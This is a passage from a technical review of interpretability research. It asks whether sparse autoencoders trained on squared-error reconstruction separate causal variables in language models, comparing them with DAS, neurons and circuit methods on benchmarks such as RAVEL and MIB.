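The SAE separates attributes well for laureates, but for cities it averages 0.58, not far above what a method could score without separating anything. This time the mask's training rewarded isolation, so the low isolation score for a city's country is better evidence of a problem in the dictionary than the similar score from Llama2-7B.

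Entity latents could explain the contrast. Large cities are common in ordinary text and most laureates are rare, so a dictionary is more likely to have a latent for Paris than for a particular chemist. But the attributes are also more closely related for cities. A city's country determines its continent and largely determines its language, while a laureate's field is only weakly related to gender or birth country. Absorption or feature hedging would therefore also harm the results for cities more. Comparing famous cities with obscure ones would help distinguish these explanations, because the attributes are related in the same way for both.

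### Does better reconstruction bring better disentanglement?

If squared error rewards capturing the wrong variation, reducing it should barely improve RAVEL scores, or even lower them. The evidence is mixed, and the effect on scores depends on how the error is reduced.

Raising L0 improves both reconstruction and disentanglement. Changing the SAE design can improve one while worsening the other. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than top-k SAEs but score higher for disentanglement on RAVEL. ReLU SAEs do poorly on both.

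Comparing SAEs at different points in training is cleaner, because the design stays the same. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 27 points during training. Disentanglement rose as squared error fell. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found no benefit from more data. A ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.657 after training on 5 million tokens, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. Those SAEs had a high L0, with about 1,300 to 1,400 active latents per token, so a high L0 doesn't guarantee a high score either.

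Some positive relation between reconstruction quality and the score is built into the test. Because SAEBench leaves out the error term, a bad reconstruction damages the model's answers whichever latents the mask selects. Chanin shuffled the directions in a trained SAE's decoder, which left the latents' activations unchanged but ruined the reconstruction. The score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, well below the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. A rise in the score early in training may therefore partly reflect less damage of this kind rather than better separation of attributes.

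In one of Gupte and colleagues' experiments, lower squared error accompanied a worse result. They compared the original SAE with two versions that had 25% and 50% of their weights removed, and with a new SAE trained on the reduced language model. They tested these on the residual stream and on the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the parts of a layer that add to the residual stream. The output score in the table is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

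| Location and SAE | Squared error | Output score | Mean disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream: original | 1.68 | 0.989 | 0.70 |
| Residual stream: 25% removed | 1.70 | 0.989 | 0.70 |
| Residual stream: 50% removed | 2.16 | 0.981 | 0.68 |
| Residual stream: newly trained | 1.49 | 0.978 | 0.67 |
| MLP output: original | 0.55 | 0.777 | 0.61 |
| MLP output: 25% removed | 0.51 | 0.714 | 0.57 |
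| MLP output: 50% removed | 0.65 | 0.604 | 0.49 |
| MLP output: newly trained | 0.35 | 0.502 | 0.36 |

At both locations, the newly trained SAE has the lowest squared error, the lowest output score and the lowest disentanglement. Disentanglement closely follows the output score but barely follows squared error. This is the mismatch Braun and colleagues described.

However, the newly trained SAEs were barely sparse, with more than 4,500 active latents per token for vectors of 2,304 numbers. On the MLP output, the new SAE's country edits scored 0.07 on cause and 0.32 on isolation. Low scores on both mean that the model usually gave neither city's answer, so the reconstruction had broken the model's recall instead of mixing up the attributes. The MLP row is also less comparable with the others because the original SAE's figures come from a run in which the language model itself had a much higher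 loss.

### Removing the differences in variance

A more direct test removes the differences in variance before training. Whitening rescales activation vectors so that every direction has the same variance, which prevents squared error from favouring directions with high overall variance. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs trained on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One configuration averaged 0.717 on RAVEL over five training runs, with 0.698 on cause and 0.736 on isolation.

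That is only 0.011 above Chanin's figure for the larger Gemma Scope SAE, and the score varied by about 0.009 between training runs. If high-variance directions were crowding out the attributes, whitening should have helped more. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the SAEs also differ in training data and design. Whitening also gives every direction equal weight, including those that later layers ignore, so squared error still doesn't follow the model's sensitivity. And the sparsity rule still favors entity latents.

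Changes aimed at the sparsity problem have had mixed results. *C²R* adds a training penalty that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL scores are about the same as the unmodified SAE's. If absorption were the main obstacle, reducing it should have raised the scores. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption further and score higher, so *C²R*'s penalty may have been too weak, or the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage may come from something other than reduced absorption.

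*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that adjusts the number of active latents to the complexity of the input. It reports an isolation score of 0.65 and notes that some other designs matched or exceeded its disentanglement only with more than 1,000 active latents. An isolation score alone is a poor basis for ranking SAEs. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, the disentanglement score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but cause and isolation had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The mask can produce a larger or smaller swap on each run, which raises one of these two scores and lowers the other by about the same amount. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.075 on cause, but only 0.004 on disentanglement, for the difference to be reliable.

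### Attributes that resist separation

Even supervised methods fall well short of a perfect score. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tested had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. When DAS learned to change one attribute in either pair, the other changed too. Multi-task DAS couldn't prevent this, although it separated language from continent. On unseen prompts, its language edits had an isolation score of 90% but worked only 20% of the time.

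The model may partly infer a city's language from its country. If so, a correct edit to the country should also change the language, and RAVEL would count that edit as a failure. The answer format causes a similar problem. Most time zones in RAVEL begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so editing the continent is likely to change the time zone too.

Verbs are an extreme case because each of the 986 has a unique past tense. Anything that identifies the past tense therefore also identifies the verb, so encoding the attribute is almost the same as encoding the entity. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS changed the past tense only 1% of the time.

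Results also depend on the layer. In Llama2-7B, the isolation score of multi-task DAS for a city's country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An SAE trained on an earlier layer could fail because the model has not yet separated the attributes there. Chanin points out that SAEBench's version of RAVEL has prompts and entities only for Gemma-2-2B, so nearly all the later SAE results come from that model.

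These limits apply to every method, so they can't explain why SAEs score lower than DAS on the same model and layer. They do affect how large a shortfall needs explaining, which on Gemma-2-2B is the gap between about 0.70 for SAEs and 0.87 for DAS. Because DAS is a supervised method, its score is only a lower bound on how much separation the model allows.

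## What do tests on tasks with a proposed algorithm show?

When researchers know roughly how a model performs a task, they can build a good dictionary by hand and measure SAEs against it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that appears only once, Mary. Earlier researchers had traced the computation to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. In simplified form, the computation has three steps.

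1. Some heads detect that John appears twice, and record the name and whether it first came before or after the other name.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last token.
3. "Name mover" heads at the last token use it to ignore John, and copy Mary to the output.

Three facts about each prompt therefore matter: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first.

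### A dictionary built from the known circuit

Makelov and colleagues gave each possible value of these facts its own direction. To get the direction for "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged a head's activation vectors over all prompts where that is true and subtracted the average over all prompts, $\bar{x}$. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

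Only three latents are active on each prompt. An edit that changes Mary to Anna subtracts Mary's direction from the activation vector and adds Anna's. The test compares the model's answer after this edit with its answer when the whole vector comes from a prompt that contains Anna in place of Mary. For edits to the indirect object and the order, the answers agreed more than 80% of the time. Edits to the subject were less informative, because leaving the vector unchanged often gave the same answer.

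This procedure doesn't use the model's output. The labels determine which latents are active, and the directions are simple averages. Makelov and colleagues also describe a version that finds the directions by minimising squared error, and they recommend that version for other tasks. The two versions give essentially the same directions when the facts vary independently, as they nearly do here. This is because the squared-error solution for each value is the average of what the other latents leave unexplained, and the other facts average out.

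So squared error can produce directions that control the model well, as long as something else decides which latents are active. But this doesn't rule out squared error as the reason sparse autoencoders miss causal variables. The variance argument is about which directions get a latent when there aren't enough for all of them, and this test doesn't address that because the hand-built dictionary guarantees a latent for every name.

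### SAEs on the same activations

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on activations from the same heads, one using only prompts from the task and the other using general web text. Both used the standard loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty.

| | Hand-built dictionary | Task SAEs | General-text SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 labelled prompts | 20,000 prompts | 250 million activation vectors |
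| Latents | Fewer than 500 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active latents | 3 | Mostly fewer than 25 | Mostly 2 to 12 |
| Latents changed per edit | 2 | 2 to 6, with partial success | Often 32 or more for a noticeable effect |

For each edit, a search algorithm picked latents to remove from the base vector or add from the source vector, to bring the result as close as possible to the source vector. The two prompts differed only in the fact being edited, so any movement towards the source was relevant. The algorithm could choose different latents for each prompt, which makes this test more lenient than a learned mask. It also kept the error term.

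Edits with the task SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits with the general-text SAEs often replaced nearly everything the SAE had represented. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs and about as well as the general-text SAEs.

Training the SAEs on the task therefore improved control without any change to the loss. That fits the view that averaging the loss over general text gives a task's variables too little weight. But the two kinds of SAE also differ in width and sparsity, and many of the general-text SAEs were poor. Between 20% and 90% of their latents never or almost never activated. Most of these SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the language model's performance, where 0% is its performance when the activations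 are replaced with their average. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively, so better-tuned SAEs might do considerably better.

The general-text SAEs had latents with recognisable meanings, such as ones that responded to one name in one role or to one order of the names. Finding these latents was evidently not enough to make small, effective edits possible.

### Occlusion: the larger variable hides the smaller one

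In one name mover head in layer 10, the query (the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to) represents both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either one changes the model's preference between the two names by roughly 0.5 logits. Yet the task SAEs learned a clear latent for almost every indirect object and for very few subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this failure feature occlusion.

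A name counted as found in a given role if some latent had an F1 score of at least 0.5 for it. F1 is high only if the latent is active on most prompts with that name in that role and on few others. No SAE found more than 22 of the 216 names as subjects. This held for dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, sparsity penalties that varied a hundredfold, and up to 6,000 passes over the data.

The directions for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this was the cause, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect object's direction from every activation vector and retrained the SAE:

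$$x_\alpha = x - \alpha\, u_{\text{object}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer indirect objects and more subjects. A toy model gave a similar result. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random directions, one from a set of longer directions and one from a set of shorter ones, with lengths matched to those in GPT-2. The SAEs easily learned a latent for each longer direction but had more trouble with the shorter ones.

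This is close to an ideal test of the claim that size matters more than effect. The names are about equally common in both roles, so frequency cannot explain the difference, and the two variables have similar effects on the output. The variables differ in length, and changing the length changed which one the SAE learned.

This result is weaker evidence that squared error is responsible. The variance argument applies only if there are too few latents or too few can be active at once. There were 8,192 latents, far more than the roughly 430 needed. A strict sparsity penalty could leave too few active, but the problem persisted across the whole range of penalties tested.

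Interference is another possible cause. The query has only 64 coordinates, so hundreds of name directions must overlap, and the encoder must detect each subject against a slightly larger contribution from the indirect object. The toy results fit this explanation. The SAEs' disadvantage on shorter directions was clear at an F1 threshold of 0.9 but shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds. The latents for shorter directions existed but responded less cleanly. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output might have the same difficulty, because it would use the same kind of encoder.

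In occlusion, too, both variables matter. It shows that training can fail to account for how much a variable affects the output, but it doesn't show that autoencoders capture useless variables instead of useful ones.

### Over-splitting: many latents for a yes-or-no variable

The order of the names has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it, but the task SAEs used ten or more in the same head's query. Each latent responded to a small group of prompts with the same order, and the groups had no obvious meaning. SAEs trained from different random starts, or on different data, learned similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the extra latents.

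Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with points in 100 dimensions. Each point was either $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2, plus random noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. They compared two SAEs:

- an ideal one, with one latent for each of the two groups;
- one with 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution as the data.

The random SAE had a lower total loss at every sparsity penalty tested. Trained SAEs with many latents also tended to use many of them.

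The average squared length of a point is $4 + 100 = 104$. The two ideal latents lie along a single line, which accounts for only $4 + 1 = 5$ of this, so they leave at least 99 unexplained. The noise contains far more variation than the variable of interest, and a dictionary with spare latents can reduce its loss by describing some of the noise.

This toy model illustrates the variance argument more directly than occlusion does, because the SAE had enough latents for the variable and used the rest on noise. But the toy model has no later layers that could use the variation within each group, so calling it noise is our choice. In GPT-2, that variation might affect the output. Makelov and colleagues accept that a binary variable may not be part of the best sparse description of the activations.

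Over-splitting also harms edits less than one might expect. Task SAEs could edit the order of the names better than any other variable. The search could pick whichever name-order latents were active on a given prompt, whereas a fixed mask would have to include all of them.

### The MIB benchmark

The evidence discussed so far comes from one small model and one task. Mueller and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on several tasks and larger models in MIB's causal variable localization track. For each task, they proposed an algorithm and tested whether each method could find the algorithm's intermediate variables.

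- **Multiple choice.** The model finds the position of the correct option, then looks up that option's letter. Easy questions give the answer in the prompt, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and harder ones come from school science tests.
- **Addition.** When adding two-digit numbers, the model carries a one if the final digits add up to 10 or more.
- **City attributes.** This is the part of RAVEL that covers country, continent and language.
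- **Indirect objects.** The model tracks the repeated name and its position separately.

Suppose that in a multiple-choice task the correct answer is option 4, labelled D, in the base prompt, and option 2, labelled M, in the source. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the label of the base prompt's second option. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer M.

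The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues took the best score among a few token positions at each layer, then averaged these scores over layers. The averages include layers where the variable may not exist, which lowers every method's score.

The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. A learned mask determined which latents, neurons or principal components to swap. SAE edits kept the base input's error term. The table gives the layer averages for Gemma-2 2B.

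| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| City: country | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| City: language | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Easy questions: answer position | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Easy questions: answer letter | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| Science questions: answer position | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
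| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Addition: carried one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

SAE latents scored below neurons on every variable, and the same was true in Llama-3.1 8B. Across both models, they scored 1 to 4 points lower on city attributes and 6 to 14 points lower on multiple choice.

When the attribute was a city's country, the SAE scored 49 on average, no better than swapping the whole vector. An edit that does nothing would also score around 50, because half the prompts test the swapped attribute and half test another. At the best layer, the SAE scored 56, compared with 65 for neurons and 67 for DAS.

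An entity code cannot explain the larger shortfall on multiple choice, since the position of the correct option isn't a property of any named entity. The variable's rarity in general text is a better candidate. Few passages depend on which of four options is correct, so a latent for this would reduce an SAE's average loss very little. DAS found the variable with only 16 directions, so it doesn't seem to need a large subspace.

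The error term is probably part of the reason the SAE mask scores lower. At the last layer and token, swapping the whole vector is guaranteed to change the answer letter, and on easy questions it scored 100 in Gemma-2. The neuron mask reached 99 at its best layer, but the SAE mask never exceeded 90. If the SAE reconstructed the vector perfectly, a mask that included every latent would have matched the whole-vector swap. Either the error term carried over information about the old answer, or training the mask failed to select enough latents.

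Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, yet a mask over them beat SAE latents by 8 to 17 points on science questions across the two models. A simple variance argument would not predict this. SAE latents did slightly better on city attributes. SAE latents also led by about 15 points on answer letters for easy questions, but Mueller and colleagues suspect that roughly 100 training examples were too few to compute good principal components.

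### Two tasks that say little about SAEs

No method found the carried one in Gemma-2. All the scores were close to 30, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. In Llama-3.1, DAS scored 54, neurons 47 and the SAE 38, but DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer rather than the carried one. It did well when the base and source prompts differed only in whether they needed a carry, so that the tens digit changed with the carry, and failed when the source numbers were random.

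If supervised training also misses a variable in the proposed algorithm, the model may not have that variable, or may store it in a form that no set of linear directions captures. Either way, the SAE's failure to find it isn't evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

MIB has no SAE entry for the indirect object task, so its results can't be used to check what Makelov and colleagues found. The task covers four attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the error is how far the logit difference between the two names is from a predicted value. For the repeated name's position, the mean squared error was 2.20 for DAS, which learns directions with supervision. That was barely better than the 2.22 for neurons, while whole heads had an error of 2.45. For the name itself, the errors were 2.08 for DAS, 2.35 for neurons and 2.82 for whole heads.

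### Better supervised methods widen the gap

In a 2025 competition based on MIB, one team entered two variants of DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe both. One variant passes the features through a curved function, tanh, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. The first produced these layer averages for Llama-3.1:

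| City attribute | New variant | DAS | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 84 | 75 | 64 |
| Country | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| Language | 72 | 63 | 55 |

The gap between the SAE and the best supervised method therefore roughly doubled, from 8–11 points to 17–20, although the SAE had not changed. The variants helped less on other tasks. On easy multiple-choice questions, the variant with the extra network raised the score for answer position from 77 to 81. On addition, the simpler variant scored 53, compared with 54 for DAS.

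Arad and colleagues caution that curved functions can find variables that the model doesn't use, so the new scores may overstate what a dictionary could achieve. No one entered a new SAE in the competition, so it didn't test whether better SAEs would narrow the gap. MIB's leaderboard stayed open to later submissions.

MIB also has a circuit track, to which three teams submitted eight methods. These methods rank a model's existing parts, such as attention heads and the connections between them, by how much each matters to a task. None of the parts are SAE latents, so progress on this track is not evidence for or against SAEs.

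### Circuits made of latents

The most favourable evidence for SAEs comes from work that builds circuits out of their latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts, using squared error and an L1 penalty.

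Each pair of prompts differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, as in "The parent" and "The parents". The model's preference for one verb form over the other, such as "is" over "are", is the metric $m$. Marks and colleagues estimated each latent's effect on it as

$$\text{effect} \approx \text{average gradient of } m \times \text{change in the latent's activation}$$

The average runs over ten steps between the latent's values on the two prompts. They kept the latents with the largest estimated effects and set all others to their average values. The remaining latents form the circuit $C$, whose faithfulness is

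$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's whole preference.

Fewer than 100 dictionary units accounted for most of the behaviour, while accounting for half of it required about 1,500 neurons. Removing the behaviour required only a few dictionary units but hundreds of neurons.

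Part of this advantage comes from the error terms, which Marks and colleagues allowed into the circuit as single units. Each error term is an entire vector, so counting it as one unit is generous, and they acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is unfair. Performance fell severely when they removed the error terms of the residual stream, and fell less when they removed those of the attention and MLP outputs.

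Another of their experiments comes closer to testing disentanglement. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They examined the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and deleted them. The table shows how well the classifier's answers matched profession and gender on a balanced set of biographies.

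| Units deleted | Match with profession | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 latents, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Deleting the latents almost eliminated the influence of gender (chance would be 50%) and left profession intact. The neurons did much worse, even though labels guided the choice. A dictionary trained on squared error therefore succeeded in separating two attributes. Deletion is easier than a swap, though, because it doesn't have to replace the old value with a specific new one.

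### Which neurons, and how many?

The advantage over neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the verb test on Llama-3.1 8B with public SAEs. They point out that the earlier comparison treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. The MLP applies a nonlinear function separately to each of its inner units, but not to its output coordinates, so single inner units are more likely to hold distinct information.

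Circuits of inner units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a more accurate way of estimating effects, about 200 inner units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, similar to the number of SAE latents needed on the MLP's output.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed two inner units linked to Texas, the model named the capital of a different state. So for at least this prompt, a few existing units carried one attribute of a city, and the researchers found them without a dictionary.

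This doesn't undermine MIB's neuron baseline, which uses coordinates of the residual stream. There, as in the MLP's output, little makes concepts align with single coordinates, so the baseline that SAEs failed to beat in MIB is, if anything, weak.

### Why latents can win on circuits and lose on MIB

Circuit tests reward using fewer units, but MIB put no penalty on the size of its masks, so a method that needs 1,500 neurons can score as well on MIB as one that needs 50 latents. An SAE can therefore concentrate a variable in fewer units without separating it any better from other variables.

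The verb test also doesn't require a latent to change only the subject's number. One that changed several other properties too would count as a success, as long as the model's prediction shifted between "is" and "are".

A circuit can also include an error term that matters among its selected units, where it can help reproduce the behaviour. In MIB, the error term always keeps its value from the base input and can only counteract the edit.

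Whether an SAE finds a variable may depend most on which variable is tested. A model needs the number of a subject whenever it predicts a present-tense verb, so a latent for number is useful on a large share of ordinary text. The position of the correct option matters only in multiple-choice questions. Standard SAE training could easily produce a latent for number but none for position, and testing both variables in the same model with the same dictionary would show whether it does.

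## Does changing the loss close the gap?

If the reconstruction loss causes the gap between SAEs and DAS, replacing that loss should narrow the gap, as long as nothing else about the dictionary changes. Researchers have tried several replacements, but they have rarely held everything else fixed and then tested control of one causal variable.

### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues came closest to changing only the loss. They trained standard SAEs and two kinds of end-to-end SAE on GPT-2 small, using the same layer, encoder design, type of sparsity penalty, initial width (46,080 latents) and training text (400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens). They tuned the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty separately for each kind. The table compares three of their SAEs from layer 6 that worsen GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts.

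| SAE | Loss, apart from the sparsity penalty | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | KL divergence at the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | KL divergence at the output, plus squared error at every later layer | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the output equally well. With the same number of active latents, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised GPT-2's loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Neither widening the standard SAE's dictionary to 76,800 latents nor doubling its training data noticeably helped. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

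The end-to-end SAEs trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures, so this advantage is less surprising than it looks. The comparison also doesn't measure whether any latent controls a single variable.

The purely end-to-end SAE also had much larger errors than the standard SAE at every later layer, so the model reached similar predictions through different intermediate states. An edit to one of its latents might affect the output through computations that the original model doesn't use. Its latents also varied between training runs with different random seeds. The version whose loss also includes errors at later layers stayed much closer to the original computation and kept most of the reduction in active latents.

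### The test on country and continent

Chaudhary and Geiger tested both kinds of end-to-end SAE on RAVEL's city data. GPT-2 small performs poorly on geography questions, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model gave correctly. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 ordered pairs. A learned mask chose which units to swap to change one attribute, and its training labels required the other attribute to stay the same.

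These are the results for country edits at layer 1, in percent except for squared error. The last column gives the model's accuracy when it receives the SAE's reconstruction with no edit.

| Units swapped | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement | Squared error | Accuracy without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 0 | 100 |
| Top-k SAE, squared error | 95 | 51 | 73 | 152 | 95 |
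| Standard SAE, squared error | 49 | 36 | 43 | 551 | 56 |
| End-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 2,245 | 67 |
| End-to-end SAE with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 2,130 | 1 |

The end-to-end SAEs beat the standard SAE here by 11 and 16 points, but both trail the top-k SAE, which was trained on squared error. At layer 5, the standard SAE scores 64, while both end-to-end SAEs score 44. The top-k SAE scores 70, neurons score 73, and DAS scores 94. Training on the output brought no consistent benefit.

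Unlike DAS, neither neurons nor the top-k SAE clearly separated country from continent, even though both scored just above 70. For country edits, both combine a cause score of about 95 with an isolation score of about 50. Swapping the whole vector would give the same pattern if the two cities shared a continent in about half the pairs, because the continent answer would stay right in those pairs. The continent edits suggest a similar share. With neurons, they scored 48 on cause and 97 on isolation, which is what an edit that changes nothing would score if 48% of pairs shared a continent. On that assumption, a method that separates nothing would get a disentanglement score of about 74.

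If 74 is the score for no separation, the SAEs that score far below it must be damaging the model's answers. The edits seem to have left out the error term, so each SAE's reconstruction errors lower its score. The end-to-end SAEs had 14 to 15 times the squared error of the top-k SAE at layer 1, as expected, since their training doesn't reward accurate reconstruction at that layer.

The test may also put the end-to-end SAEs at a disadvantage, because it replaces only the activation vector for the city's name, while end-to-end training replaces the vectors of all tokens with reconstructions. Later layers therefore receive a mixture of original and reconstructed vectors that did not occur in training. At layer 5, damage from the reconstructions explains the gap less completely. Without an edit, the model answered 61% to 84% of prompts correctly with the end-to-end reconstructions and 77% to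 86% with the standard ones, a smaller difference than the 20 points between their scores for country edits.

In the table, accuracy with the second end-to-end SAE is 1% without an edit, yet country edits succeed 86% of the time. This difference is hard to believe, because a mixture of two reconstructions should not normally work far better than either one alone. One of the two measurements may be wrong.

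The SAEs also came from three different developers and differed in width, sparsity and activation function. Any of these differences could explain the top-k SAE's lead. Because the same 40 cities appear in training and testing, the experiment can't show whether a dictionary works only for those cities. The experiment doesn't support the claim that squared error causes the gap, but the SAEs are too poorly matched for it to refute that claim.

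### How an output loss can still merge attributes

If the end-to-end SAEs had reconstructed well and still failed to separate country from continent, that would be evidence against the narrow claim that squared error is the wrong measure of error. It would be much weaker evidence against the broader claim that any loss that ignores the task will miss the variable, because an output loss also ignores the task.

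In the earlier example, a city's vector is the sum of a country, a continent, a language and a remainder, each of length 5 and at right angles to the others. If the remainder has no effect on the output, an end-to-end SAE can drop it without increasing its loss, whereas squared error would still penalize leaving it out. The end-to-end SAE then no longer needs separate latents for Paris and Lyon, which is an improvement over storing each city.

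The SAE still has to represent the three remaining parts. It could use one latent for France, one for Europe and one for French, with activations that add up to 15. Or it could use a single latent that points along the sum of all three, with an activation of $\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$. Both versions give the later layers the same vector, so the KL divergence is zero either way. The merged latent has a lower sparsity penalty, and therefore a lower end-to-end loss.

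Swapping that latent for its Japanese counterpart changes all three attributes together, just as swapping city latents would. Montreal would need a different latent that combines Canada with French, but splitting either latent into its parts would not lower the loss as long as the dictionary has room for the combinations that occur.

The KL divergence evaluates the model's predictions without edits, whereas isolation depends on what the model predicts when one attribute changes and the others don't. Ordinary text seldom shows such a change for a city, and averaging over general text further weakens the training signal for isolation.

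This example suggests that edits to unseen cities would test end-to-end training better than isolation does. If squared error makes dictionaries store individual cities, an output loss should help most with these edits, because a code for individual cities fails on cities it hasn't stored. Chaudhary and Geiger's data can't show whether this happens.

### Adding the model's responses to the training

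Some methods keep the reconstruction loss and add information about the rest of the model. Olmo and colleagues changed how a top-k SAE chooses its active latents by also using the gradient of the output, so a latent with a small activation but a strong effect can be selected. At a given sparsity, the modified SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour better, and its latents were on average more effective for steering. This supports the view that activation size alone is a poor guide to which latents matter. But steering effectiveness is more like the cause score than the disentanglement score, because a latent that changes several attributes at once can steer very well.

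*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that training on squared error as usual, and adding the KL divergence to the loss only in a short final stage, preserves the model's predictions about as well as full end-to-end training and takes less compute. The resulting autoencoders had mixed scores on SAEBench, so preserving the output and having useful latents seem to be partly separate goals.

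Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to reward causal effects in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small two-block transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. They then trained SAEs on the output of the first block. Some latents tracked meaningful properties, such as whether a word was an adjective or whether an expression needed exactly one more part.

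These latents had no visible effect on the model. Menon and colleagues held the adjective latent at each of ten values between minus and plus its maximum while the model generated text, and the mix of parts of speech hardly changed. Holding the latent for "one more part" at extreme values did not change how many parts the model added.

They then added a third term to the loss. Let $G(h)$ be the logits that result when the decoder and the rest of the model process the latents $h$. For two tokens with latents $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a random mixing weight $t$ between 0 and 1, the new term is

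$$\big\lVert\, G\big(t h_1 + (1-t) h_2\big) - \big[\,t\,G(h_1) + (1-t)\,G(h_2)\,\big] \big\rVert^2$$

Latents halfway between those of two tokens should give logits halfway between those tokens' logits. The second token is the one in the same sequence whose latents are closest to the first token's. This needs no labels.

With the extra term, the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had predictable effects. For example, raising the adjective latent made the model produce more nouns, which follow adjectives in this grammar. Squared error and the sparsity rule remained in the loss, so the new term seems responsible for these effects.

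However, the method found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or in the bracket and arithmetic languages. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the new loss term, which rewards a nearly linear path from latent to output. The model needs no attention to predict what can follow an adjective, because the options are the same whatever the rest of the sentence, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is the subject or the object.

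A city's country is more like the noun, because the model has to use attention to move it from the city's name to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, DAS scores at the city's name fall after layer 7 because the information has moved to other tokens. A loss term that disfavours effects through attention may therefore do little to help sparse autoencoders capture a city's country.

Whenever an edit noticeably changed the mix of parts of speech, the share of grammatical sentences also dropped sharply. This resembles a high cause score with a low isolation score, but Menon and colleagues did not measure isolation as RAVEL does or compare their latents with DAS.

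### Reweighting squared error

If squared error gives too much weight to high-variance directions, reducing that weight should help. Cui and colleagues did the reverse. Their loss multiplies the error in each coordinate by a weight before squaring it:

$$\lVert \Gamma (x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(s_1^\alpha, s_2^\alpha, \ldots)$$

Here $s_i$ is a variance, which they use as a rough sign that a dimension represents a single concept. With $\alpha = 1$, if one coordinate has four times the variance of another, its squared error counts 16 times as much.

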